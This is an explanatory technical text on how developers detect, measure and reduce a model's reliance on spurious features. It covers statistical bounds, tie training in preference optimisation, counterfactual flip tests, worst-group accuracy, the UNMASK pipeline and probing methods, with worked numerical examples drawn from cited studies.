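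An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, say 2 percentage points, and treats any smaller difference as unimportant. She then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. At the 5% level, she rejects it only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points. If the model's accuracy is really 90% on both backgrounds, she needs about 4,900 pictures of cows on each to have a 90% chance of rejecting it. The number of pictures needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so no finite number is enough for a margin of zero.

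A difference in accuracy is only one form of dependence. Mutual information covers every form, so a proof that it is small would establish much more. But researchers can prove only a limited amount about it from a sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution can't exceed the order of ln N, where N is the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this as a requirement that the number of samples grow exponentially with the mutual information.

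This limit rarely matters when checking for spurious properties. With 10,000 samples, ln N is about 9.2, while the mutual information between any property and a two-valued label is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The limit matters when both variables carry a lot of information, as when measuring how much information about a photograph a network's activations retain.

A developer who wants to rule out a correlation needs the opposite guarantee, that the mutual information is at most some small amount. This is possible when both variables have a few known values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) starts from the error in the observed proportions. With k possible combinations of values and 95% confidence, the total error is at most

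√((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2)/0.05)).

For two backgrounds, two answers and 10,000 pictures, this is about 0.034, which is small enough to be useful. For a property with 1,000 values, it is about 0.53 out of a maximum of 2.

For a continuous property, no such guarantee exists without further assumptions. For example, we could divide the range of a picture's average brightness, measured very precisely, into a trillion equally likely intervals and toss a coin for each one to decide whether pictures in it show cows or camels. Brightness would then determine the label completely. But in a dataset of 10,000 pictures, the chance that at least two pictures share an interval is only about 1 in 20,000, so the labels would look exactly like independent coin tosses. A method that never understated the mutual information would therefore have to report the maximum even when brightness was independent of the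 label. In practice, the developer assumes that no relationship this irregular exists or that no network could learn it.

### Assignment by chance

A developer who controls how the data are produced can avoid some of these problems. Suppose she has 10,000 photographs of empty landscapes and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to insert a cow or a camel. Nothing in the photograph affects the coin, so the animal is independent of the grass, the camera, the height of the horizon and every other property the landscape had before the toss, whether or not anyone thought of it. The animal is also independent of any combination of these properties, because combinations are fixed before the toss too.

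The guarantee doesn't cover properties that enter after the toss or come with the animal. If the inserted cows come from a good camera and the camels from old phones, the animal's resolution still predicts the label. The developer could process every animal picture the same way, but she would again have to think of the differences herself. A model that learned to rely on grass in earlier training will also keep doing so unless further training on the randomised data removes that reliance.

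Labels assigned by coin toss are independent of the items' properties, but any finite set of tosses will still show chance correlations. The correlation between the label and an unrelated yes-or-no property varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 items. Among a million such properties, all independent of one another, the largest chance correlation is typically about five standard deviations from zero, or 0.05. Someone who guessed the label from that property would be right about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

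The largest correlation depends only weakly on the number of properties. Even with a trillion of them, it would be about 0.07. A perfect match, like the function h that lists the cow photographs, is guaranteed only when we consider something like all possible properties.

Unlike the human bias in Gardner and colleagues' model, a chance correlation shrinks as the dataset grows. With a million items, the largest of a million chance correlations would be about 0.005. A fresh set of tosses also reveals it, because there is no reason to expect the same property to match again. The developer can balance the properties she can list exactly, and rely on the coin tosses only for the rest.

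Data for training chat models are often produced in nearly the opposite way. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled the winner and the other the loser. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) analyses datasets in which a stronger model always writes the winner and a weaker one always writes the loser. Any habit that differs between the two models then predicts the label. If the stronger model uses bulleted lists in 70% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, picking the response with a list, and guessing when both or neither have one, identifies the winner 70% of the time. The bias can be stronger within particular kinds of prompt.

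Choosing the winner at random would remove this correlation, but the labels would then carry no information about which response is better. If the two responses are equally good, a random label loses no such information.

### Random labels on equal pairs

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) base a training method, which they call tie training, on this exception. They add pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in spurious properties, choose the winner of each pair at random, and train on these "ties" together with the ordinary pairs.

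Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that adjusts a model so that it scores winners above losers. If m is the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In a tie, the two responses are equally good and each is equally likely to be labelled the winner. A model that is indifferent has m = 0 and a loss of 0.69 whichever response wins. A model that scores the longer response higher by 2 has a loss of 0.13 when that response wins and 2.13 when it loses, an average of 1.13. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards indifference. Since the responses are equally good, the model can become indifferent only by reducing the weight on whatever spurious properties distinguish them.

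The theorems concern models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, under the assumption that score differences stay small. The case with one essential and one spurious feature shows how they work. Let μ_E and μ_S be the winner's average advantage in each feature, and let c be the average product of the two differences, with each feature scaled so that its squared difference averages 1. With unlimited data, the weight on the spurious feature is

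w_S = (2/β) × (μ_S − cμ_E)/(1 − c²),

where β is a training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it vanishes only in special cases, and that more data of the same kind won't remove it. The special case here, μ_S = cμ_E, is plausible. It holds when the spurious feature S predicts the winner only to the extent that its overlap with the essential feature E implies, so knowing S doesn't improve a linear prediction once E is known. This is a linear version of the conditional independence described at the start of this section. In this idealised model, then, even a strong correlation between length and quality is harmless unless winners are longer than their quality would explain.

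Adding ties shrinks the spurious weight. Let α be the fraction of ordinary pairs and σ² the average squared spurious difference in the ties, compared with 1 in the ordinary pairs. If c = 0, the ties multiply the weight by

α / (α + (1 − α)σ²).

With 30% ties and σ² = 5, the factor is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 0.32. The weight reaches zero only if every pair is a tie, in which case the model learns nothing about quality. With many features, the theorem needs an extra condition to exclude sets of ties that would increase the model's reliance on spurious features.

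Moya and colleagues found that simulated linear models matched these predictions. They then trained a small neural network on data that mixed the essential and spurious features, and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as they increased the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

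Their test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model that had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Seven other attributes, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, didn't matter but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. Two versions of the model trained on data in which 30% of the examples were ties, meaning pairs of equally good hotels. In one version the tied hotels differed as much as possible in the spurious attributes, and in the other they differed little.

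| Training data | Accuracy, correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The tie-trained models had more training data in total, but that can't explain why high-contrast ties worked better than the same number of low-contrast ones. Some reliance probably remained. A model that ignored all seven attributes should score about the same in every column, but the best model still lost nearly ten points when the correlation disappeared.

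Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. Some ties increase the total reliance on spurious features, because training on a pair that differs in several of them can lower the weight on one and raise it on another. They propose choosing the ties on which the model has the strongest preference. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the spurious feature was the number of emojis in a response, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

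In all these experiments, the researchers knew which features were essential because they had built the data. With real responses, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify but argue that near-equality is enough if the pairs differ much more in their spurious properties than in quality. Their experiments with near-ties support this, though they have no guarantee of how much error the method tolerates.

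Random errors of judgement probably matter less than systematic ones. Suppose the judge unknowingly favours long responses and rates two responses as equal when one is a unit longer and k units worse. Training on random labels for that pair pushes the model towards giving both the same score, which requires w_S = k × w_E. The model then learns to trade quality for length at the same rate as the judge.

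## Changing one property and watching the output

The most direct way to check whether a model relies on a property is to change only that property in an input and see whether the output changes. This detects the network that combines background with resolution, which comparing whole groups of pictures does not.

To measure this, a developer takes n pictures and makes a second version of each in which only the background S differs. If x_i is a picture and x_i′ is its edited version, then

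flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x_i) ≠ f(x_i′)) / n.

The essential property E is the same within each pair, so a model that relies on E alone has a flip rate of zero. The pictures need no labels, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other.

The flip rate ignores changes in confidence. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, use a measure called the spurious score, which is based on the probability that the model gives to the associated class once a signal has been added to the picture. That probability alone would mislead, because it is high for any picture that belongs to the class anyway, so they subtract the probability the model gave before. If f_c is the probability of the associated class c, then

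spurious score = share of test pictures x with f_c(x with the signal) − f_c(x) > ε.

The threshold ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, so it is 0.1 for ten classes. Suppose that adding a yellow square raises the probability of class c from 0.02 to 0.35 in one picture, from 0.01 to 0.04 in another and from 0.97 to 0.99 in a third. Only the first rise exceeds 0.1, so the score is 1/3. The third picture could not have counted, whatever the network had learned, because its probability started above 0.9.

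The score counts pictures instead of averaging the changes, which matters for the network that combines background and resolution. Adding grass raises the probability of "cow" in high-resolution pictures and lowers it in low-resolution ones. If half of the pictures are high-resolution, the average change is zero but the spurious score is 0.5.

### Three pictures in 60,000

Yang and colleagues used the score to test how rare a spurious property can be and still affect a network. They took three standard image collections with 50,000 to 60,000 training pictures each, added a fixed pattern to a few pictures from one class, and trained five networks on each altered dataset. The patterns included small shapes and random noise covering the whole picture. With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score rose significantly between zero and three marked pictures for all three collections and both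 classes tested. In some cases, one marked picture was enough.

The networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed, but it dropped significantly when Yang and colleagues added the pattern to the same pictures. A developer who checked only ordinary test accuracy would have missed this drop.

Dataset statistics would probably not have revealed the pattern either. If the class makes up a tenth of 60,000 pictures and three of its pictures carry the pattern, the correlation between pattern and class is about 0.02. The chance that three randomly chosen pictures all come from that class is 1 in 1,000, which is far too high to be significant after correcting for thousands of tested properties.

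Strong noise over a whole picture is unusually distinctive, so a model may need more examples to pick up a natural property. But Yang and colleagues mention a natural case from earlier research. The training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

### Averages and worst groups

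When a property is hard to edit, such as the hospital a tissue sample came from, the developer can instead sort the test pictures into groups by class and spurious property, and compute the accuracy within each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy.

Delzer and Bender give a real example of how much an overall average can hide. They trained a network to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, using pictures in which the brightness of the background matched the class 98% of the time. The validation pictures had the same correlation:

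| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, usual background | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| Other class, usual background | 98 | 97 | 99% |
| One class, unusual background | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Other class, unusual background | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All pictures | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |

The paper reports only summary figures, but no other counts fit them. Overall accuracy is 97.5%, the mean of the four group accuracies is 49.7%, and the worst-group accuracy is zero. On a test set with 400 pictures in each group, the same network scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group.

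Worst-group accuracy is useful only on new pictures. This network had classified all its training pictures correctly, including the few with unusual backgrounds, because it could memorise them. The measure is also very noisy for small groups. In a group of two pictures, it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right 70% of the time would get both right in about half of samples.

Even a reliably measured worst-group accuracy is weaker evidence than a prediction that flips when only one property changes. Cows on sand may be harder to recognise because photographers stood further away. A model could then do badly on them without relying on the sand.

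The same danger arises with properties that people can't see. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) selected breast MRI images so that all those with tumours came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all those without came from scanners of another. They report that people can't tell the two field strengths apart by eye. Two networks reached 99% accuracy on validation images selected in the same way, but only 52% and 55% on images from randomly chosen patients.

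Other perfect correlations did much less harm. When the type of surgery planned for the patient determined the label, accuracy on the random patients was 74% and 77%, only slightly lower than for networks trained without any deliberate correlation. So even a perfect correlation in a dataset doesn't show that a model trained on it will rely on the property.

### Repairs with little data

Delzer and Bender mainly asked whether existing methods can repair a biased network when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. Besides the squares, they used photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark of varying opacity, photographs of blond and non-blond people with gender as the spurious property, and tissue slides whose tint differed between two hospitals. Each of these datasets had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with eight training pictures and two validation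 pictures in each rare group. A fifth dataset had 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with their stage of growth.

The five methods applied to the same biased networks included deep feature reweighting, group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Deep feature reweighting refits the final layer on a balanced set. Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where its errors are largest. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious property. P-ClArC removes that direction from the activations, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

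The last method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), reverses the test of reliance by starting from a change in the output, so nobody has to name the property beforehand. An image generator alters a picture until the network's output changes to another class, and a teacher then judges whether the picture really shows that class. If it doesn't, the network was responding to a non-essential property, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

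The table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) on test pictures for the follicle dataset and for the other datasets' versions that have two rare groups. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
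| Blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Tissue slides | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, but none made the networks reliable across all the datasets. CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. The comparison somewhat favours CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. Bender also helped invent CFKD. In a version of the tissue slides with only one rare group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

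Reweighting probably did badly because it had only 32 pictures, all from the network's training set. For the follicles, it had 372 pictures and achieved the best worst-group accuracy.

A developer would rarely have the true group labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by making a heatmap of the regions that influenced each answer and clustering similar heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. Some of these took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious property could have done the same.

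### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for spurious properties and the test of reliance for models that classify text. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, and two older language models fine-tuned on it, BERT and RoBERTa. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time. It proposes surface properties, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes a line of code to detect each one.
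2. Qwen3-32B, a language model from a different developer, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that doesn't match. A program merges near-duplicates. This step reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The program tests every property for association with every label, correcting for the number of tests. It repeats the test on examples held back for this purpose and keeps the ten highest-scoring properties.
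4. A screening test looks at examples where the property is present but the correct label is not the associated one, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the property without changing the correct label. The code from the first step confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. The program discards the edit if the labels disagree.
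6. A paired t-test compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The property counts as exploited if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is significant at the 0.01 level.

Language models propose the properties, repair the code, write the edits and check the labels, so their errors can affect the result even though the tests are statistical.

The screening test compares two proportions. Suppose that 300 sentence pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 900 pairs without a negation, it makes the same mistake 90 times. The rates are r₁ = 0.20 and r₂ = 0.10, and the pooled rate is r = 150/1,200 = 0.125. The test statistic is

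z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.10 / 0.022 ≈ 4.5,

well above the threshold of 2.33 for a one-sided test at the 0.01 level. The model may still not rely on negation, because sentences with negations could differ from the others in length or topic. This is why the edits are needed. In the experiment, all ten properties passed the screening on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

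The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the property is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Property | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop for BERT (points) | Edited pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
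| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

A strong correlation in the dataset probably doesn't guarantee reliance, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence for this, doesn't show it. The average drop was nearly as large as for negation. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so its failure to detect one is little evidence against reliance.

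RoBERTa provides better evidence. It was tested on the same edits as BERT, but changing three of the properties that BERT exploited moved RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to these properties, which is too strong for samples of 47 to 78 pairs.

Finding that a model relies on a property also doesn't measure how often that reliance leads to wrong answers. The edits indicate that both BERT and RoBERTa rely on shared words. HANS, another set of sentence pairs, includes pairs whose words overlap heavily but whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On one group of these pairs, BERT was right about 10% of the time and RoBERTa 81%.

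Some of the edits contain errors. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. In the other five pairs, the edit had softened or narrowed the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A model that relied only on meaning should respond to such a change. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, that model's average probability of contradiction could fall by as much as 10 points. The reported drops for the contradiction properties range from about 7 to 10 points. Editing errors probably don't explain all of these drops, since the reviewer considered the five cases borderline and some of the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's output. But a threshold of 3 points seems low for edits with this error rate.

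The automated procedure doesn't settle which properties are essential either. In a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the edits confirmed all ten properties on both models. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which clearly shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the property with the largest effect was the use of insults like "idiot" and "stupid", which seem relevant to toxicity. For film reviews, by contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava treat sentiment words as part of what the task measures.

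### What the edits leave out

UNMASK tests only properties that a language model proposes and a line of code can detect. This leaves out topic and style, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. The list can also miss obvious properties. Those it found in the online comments covered six of the eight social groups annotated there, but not men or women. In one part of a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, none of 95 candidate properties was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava note that they cannot tell whether that part has no spurious surface properties or only ones that their code can't express.

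The result also depends on which examples are edited. Suppose a network answers "cow" whenever a picture contains a cow or grass. Removing the grass from pictures of cows never changes its answer, because the cow is enough, but removing it from pictures of camels on grass does. According to their appendix, Ravuru and Srivastava edited only examples whose label matched the property, which is like editing only the cows on grass. If such edits don't change the output, the model may still use the property but have enough other evidence without it. This could be why removing words like "excellent" from film reviews had almost no effect, since a long positive review contains many other signs of approval.

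The result also depends on what the developer changes the property to. Lynch and colleagues built a dataset whose training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. A network could use the background to narrow the breed down to two. Replacing a beach with snow would then not change its output, but replacing it with a desert might. When Lynch and colleagues swapped the backgrounds between the two pairs, an ordinarily trained network classified only 47% of the pictures correctly.

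Edits usually change other properties besides the intended one. Pasting a cow onto sand may leave a faint outline around the cow and make the lighting inconsistent. To estimate the effect of these changes, the developer can paste the same cow onto a different pasture as a control. If that flips the answer as often as sand does, the flips probably come from the pasting. Text edits have a similar problem. When several spurious properties occur in one example, UNMASK by default removes them together, so the measured drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

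*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes how a repair that passes the test for one property can make a model rely more on another. Suppose that background and resolution always coincide in the training data and match the animal in 90% of pictures. If the animal is too blurred to recognise, a well-calibrated network gives "cow" a probability of 90% when both properties point to it, which is ln 9, or about 2.2, in log-odds. Suppose the network gets 1.1 from each property. Changing only the resolution reverses the sign of its contribution, so the log-odds become 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, a probability of 50%.

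Now the developer randomises the backgrounds and retrains the network. Resolution has to supply the whole 2.2, so changing it moves the probability of "cow" from 90% to 10%. The test on backgrounds would show complete success, even though the network's reliance on resolution has doubled. That reliance would not have grown if background and resolution had been independent among cows and among camels, because each would have supplied its own evidence from the start.

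### No change in 3,000 pairs

Suppose a developer edits the backgrounds of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, and the model's answer never changes. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, that is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n pairs without a flip give the bound

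p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Edited pairs can establish such a bound with far fewer pictures. In the earlier example of an equivalence test, it took about 4,900 pictures each of cows on grass and cows on sand to show that accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points. With edited pairs, the difference in accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, and 150 pairs without a flip are enough to put the flip rate below 2%.

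But a flip rate of 0.1% can matter. A system that processes a million pictures a day could give up to 1,000 answers that depend on the background. The developer would need about 3 million pairs without a flip to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The bound applies only to the property that the developer changed. A network that had learned a noise pattern from three marked pictures could still pass the background test perfectly. Testing more properties weakens the bound for each. With 20 properties and 3,000 pairs for each, the developer can be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below about 0.2%.

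The bound also applies only to pictures like those she sampled. If 1% of them were taken at night, the test includes about 30 night pictures, and the bound for night pictures is about 9.5%. If the sample has no night pictures, the test gives no bound for them.

The calculation also assumes that the edits leave the essential property, E, unchanged. If 6% of them alter the correct answer, as in the audit of UNMASK's edits, even a model that relies only on E could change its answer on about 180 of 3,000 pairs. The bound is therefore most useful for exact changes such as file compression, where the developer knows what the edit did to every picture.

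## Searching a model's internal representation with probes

A developer can look for a property in the activations that a model computes on the way to an answer. She can do this even when she can't edit the property cleanly, for example because that would mean rescanning a patient on a machine that the hospital no longer owns, or rewriting a tweet as someone thirty years older would have written it.

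The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations. To find out whether a cow classifier encodes the background, the developer:

1. runs a few thousand pictures through the classifier and saves the activations at one layer;
2. labels each picture "grass" or "sand";
3. trains the probe to predict these labels from the saved activations, while the classifier itself stays frozen;
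4. measures the probe's accuracy on pictures that it did not train on.

She compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common background. If 90% of the pictures show grass, 90% accuracy is no evidence that the model represents the background. She should also test the probe on pictures in which animal and background are independent, because otherwise it can predict grass by detecting a cow.

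Accuracy well above the baseline shows that the activations carry something that predicts the background. Accuracy at the baseline shows much less.

### A background that a linear probe misses

Take the earlier network that answers "cow" for high-resolution green pictures and low-resolution beige ones. Suppose the layer before its answer holds two numbers, r for the resolution and c for the animal it is about to name:

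| Picture | r | c | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution, called "cow" | 1 | 1 | Green |
| Low resolution, called "cow" | 0 | 1 | Beige |
| High resolution, called "camel" | 1 | 0 | Beige |
| Low resolution, called "camel" | 0 | 0 | Green |

The background is beige exactly when r and c differ, which is the XOR function again. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of r and c and turns it into a probability. Both r and c average 1/2 among green pictures and among beige ones, so no weights give one group a higher average sum. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, ordinary training pushes both weights to zero, and the probe gives every picture a 50% chance of being green. A line drawn by hand could get three of the four kinds right, but training doesn't produce it because the loss on the fourth outweighs the gain on the other three.

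A probe with a hidden layer needs only two hidden units, one computing max(0, r − c) and the other max(0, c − r). Their sum is 0 for green pictures and 1 for beige ones, so this probe is always right. A developer who reports that a probe found nothing therefore has to say which kind of probe she used.

### Usable information

Mutual information can't express this difference. Between the background and the pair (r, c) it is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever probe the developer has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that depends on a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Score a prediction by −ln of the probability it gives to the correct value. Let H_V(S) be the lowest average score that a predictor in V can reach without seeing the activations A, and H_V(S | A) the lowest it can reach with them.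 The usable information is

I_V(A → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | A).

In the example, the V-information is 0 for linear probes and 0.69 for probes with two hidden units. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans, though almost none of it is usable by anyone who can't break the code.

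Further processing can increase usable information, although it never increases mutual information. If the next layer computed |r − c|, a linear probe on that layer would recover the background perfectly, even though a linear probe one layer earlier found nothing. A developer who probes only one layer can therefore miss that the model encodes the background.

Restricting the predictors also makes the quantity easier to estimate. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N samples is within

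4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value. Here R measures how well the predictors can fit random noise in a sample of that size, and B limits how extreme their log-probabilities can be. If the probes never give a value a probability below 5%, B is about 3. With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then about 0.16, which is nearly a quarter of the maximum. A million pictures reduce it to 0.016. This gives the developer the upper bound that she couldn't get for mutual information with a continuous property, but it covers only the predictors in V.

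### Encoded without being needed

Researchers once commonly took a successful probe as evidence that the model used the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, keeping only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with the task because it never varied. They then froze one of these networks and trained a probe on it to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same type of network was trained on equally many ordinary pairs, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

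Most of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures were 63.1% and 63.8%. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it varied but predicted nothing. A probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less.

The experiments show that networks encode properties that are useless for their training task, but don't quite show that the networks ignore those properties. A network trained only on the past tense might behave oddly on the present tense, and a probe can't show whether it does.

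Image networks provide more direct evidence. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) studied photographs of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the layer just before the output, they made heatmaps of the regions that influenced it and measured what share of the highlighted area fell on the patch. In a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, this share ranged from 0 to 0.8 across neurons. In a vision transformer, which can combine distant parts of an image at every layer, it averaged 0.23, and no clear group of patch neurons stood out. Some of the transformer's components responded to both the patch and the lesion.

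Disconnecting the convolutional network's neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with an added patch only from 37% to 40%. Deep feature reweighting, which refits just the final layer, raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the average score of the neurons still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. In the transformer, it raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%, and the average score didn't fall. The networks apparently came to rely much less on the patch while still encoding it. When Le and colleagues instead pruned patch-encoding connections throughout the convolutional network, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of these connections probably also helped to identify malignant lesions.

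The comparison between the two types of network is less certain. A heatmap shows where a neuron is sensitive, which doesn't establish what a probe could predict from it, and the transformer's low scores may partly reflect blurrier heatmaps. But an earlier study supports the comparison. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Keeping only the 100 neurons most focused on the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to 68% in a convolutional network, but selecting neurons this way didn't help in a transformer. A learned linear recombination of all the neurons reached 82% in the convolutional network. Information about the background seems to lie along directions that combine many neurons.

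### Removing a direction

If a property lies along certain directions, a developer can remove them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by training a linear probe with weights w, scaled to length 1, and subtracting its direction from the activations h:

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

That probe was now useless, so they trained another on h′, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common value. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

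The table shows three results for BERT's accuracy at predicting words (%). As a control, they removed equally many random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
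| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

When BERT's input included the word it had to predict, a probe could easily predict phrase starts, but removing information about them didn't lower BERT's accuracy. When the word was hidden, removing this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did, so BERT may use it a little in that setting. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weak because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones lowered accuracy almost as much.

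### When the probe uses the wrong feature

The method assumes that the probe's direction represents the property itself. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this assumption can fail even when the property's own features are enough for the probe to reach 100% accuracy.

Suppose a layer holds a number a for the animal, 1 for cow and −1 for camel, and a number g for the background, positive for grass and negative for sand. In the usual pairings g is 1 or −1, and in the unusual ones it is 3 or −3. The sign of g always gives the background. But the proof concerns training that maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and other common training methods tend towards the same solution. A probe that uses g alone has a margin of 1. A probe that uses a + g has a margin of √2, or about 1.41,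 so training chooses it. Removing its direction then replaces a with (a − g)/2:

| Picture | a | g | a after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Camel on grass | −1 | 3 | −2 |

A classifier that used only the animal feature a was right about every picture and ignored the background. After removing the background information, it can't tell a cow on grass from a camel on sand. Under amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had relied on the background. The random control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random directions are unlikely to line up with the direction that encodes the animal.

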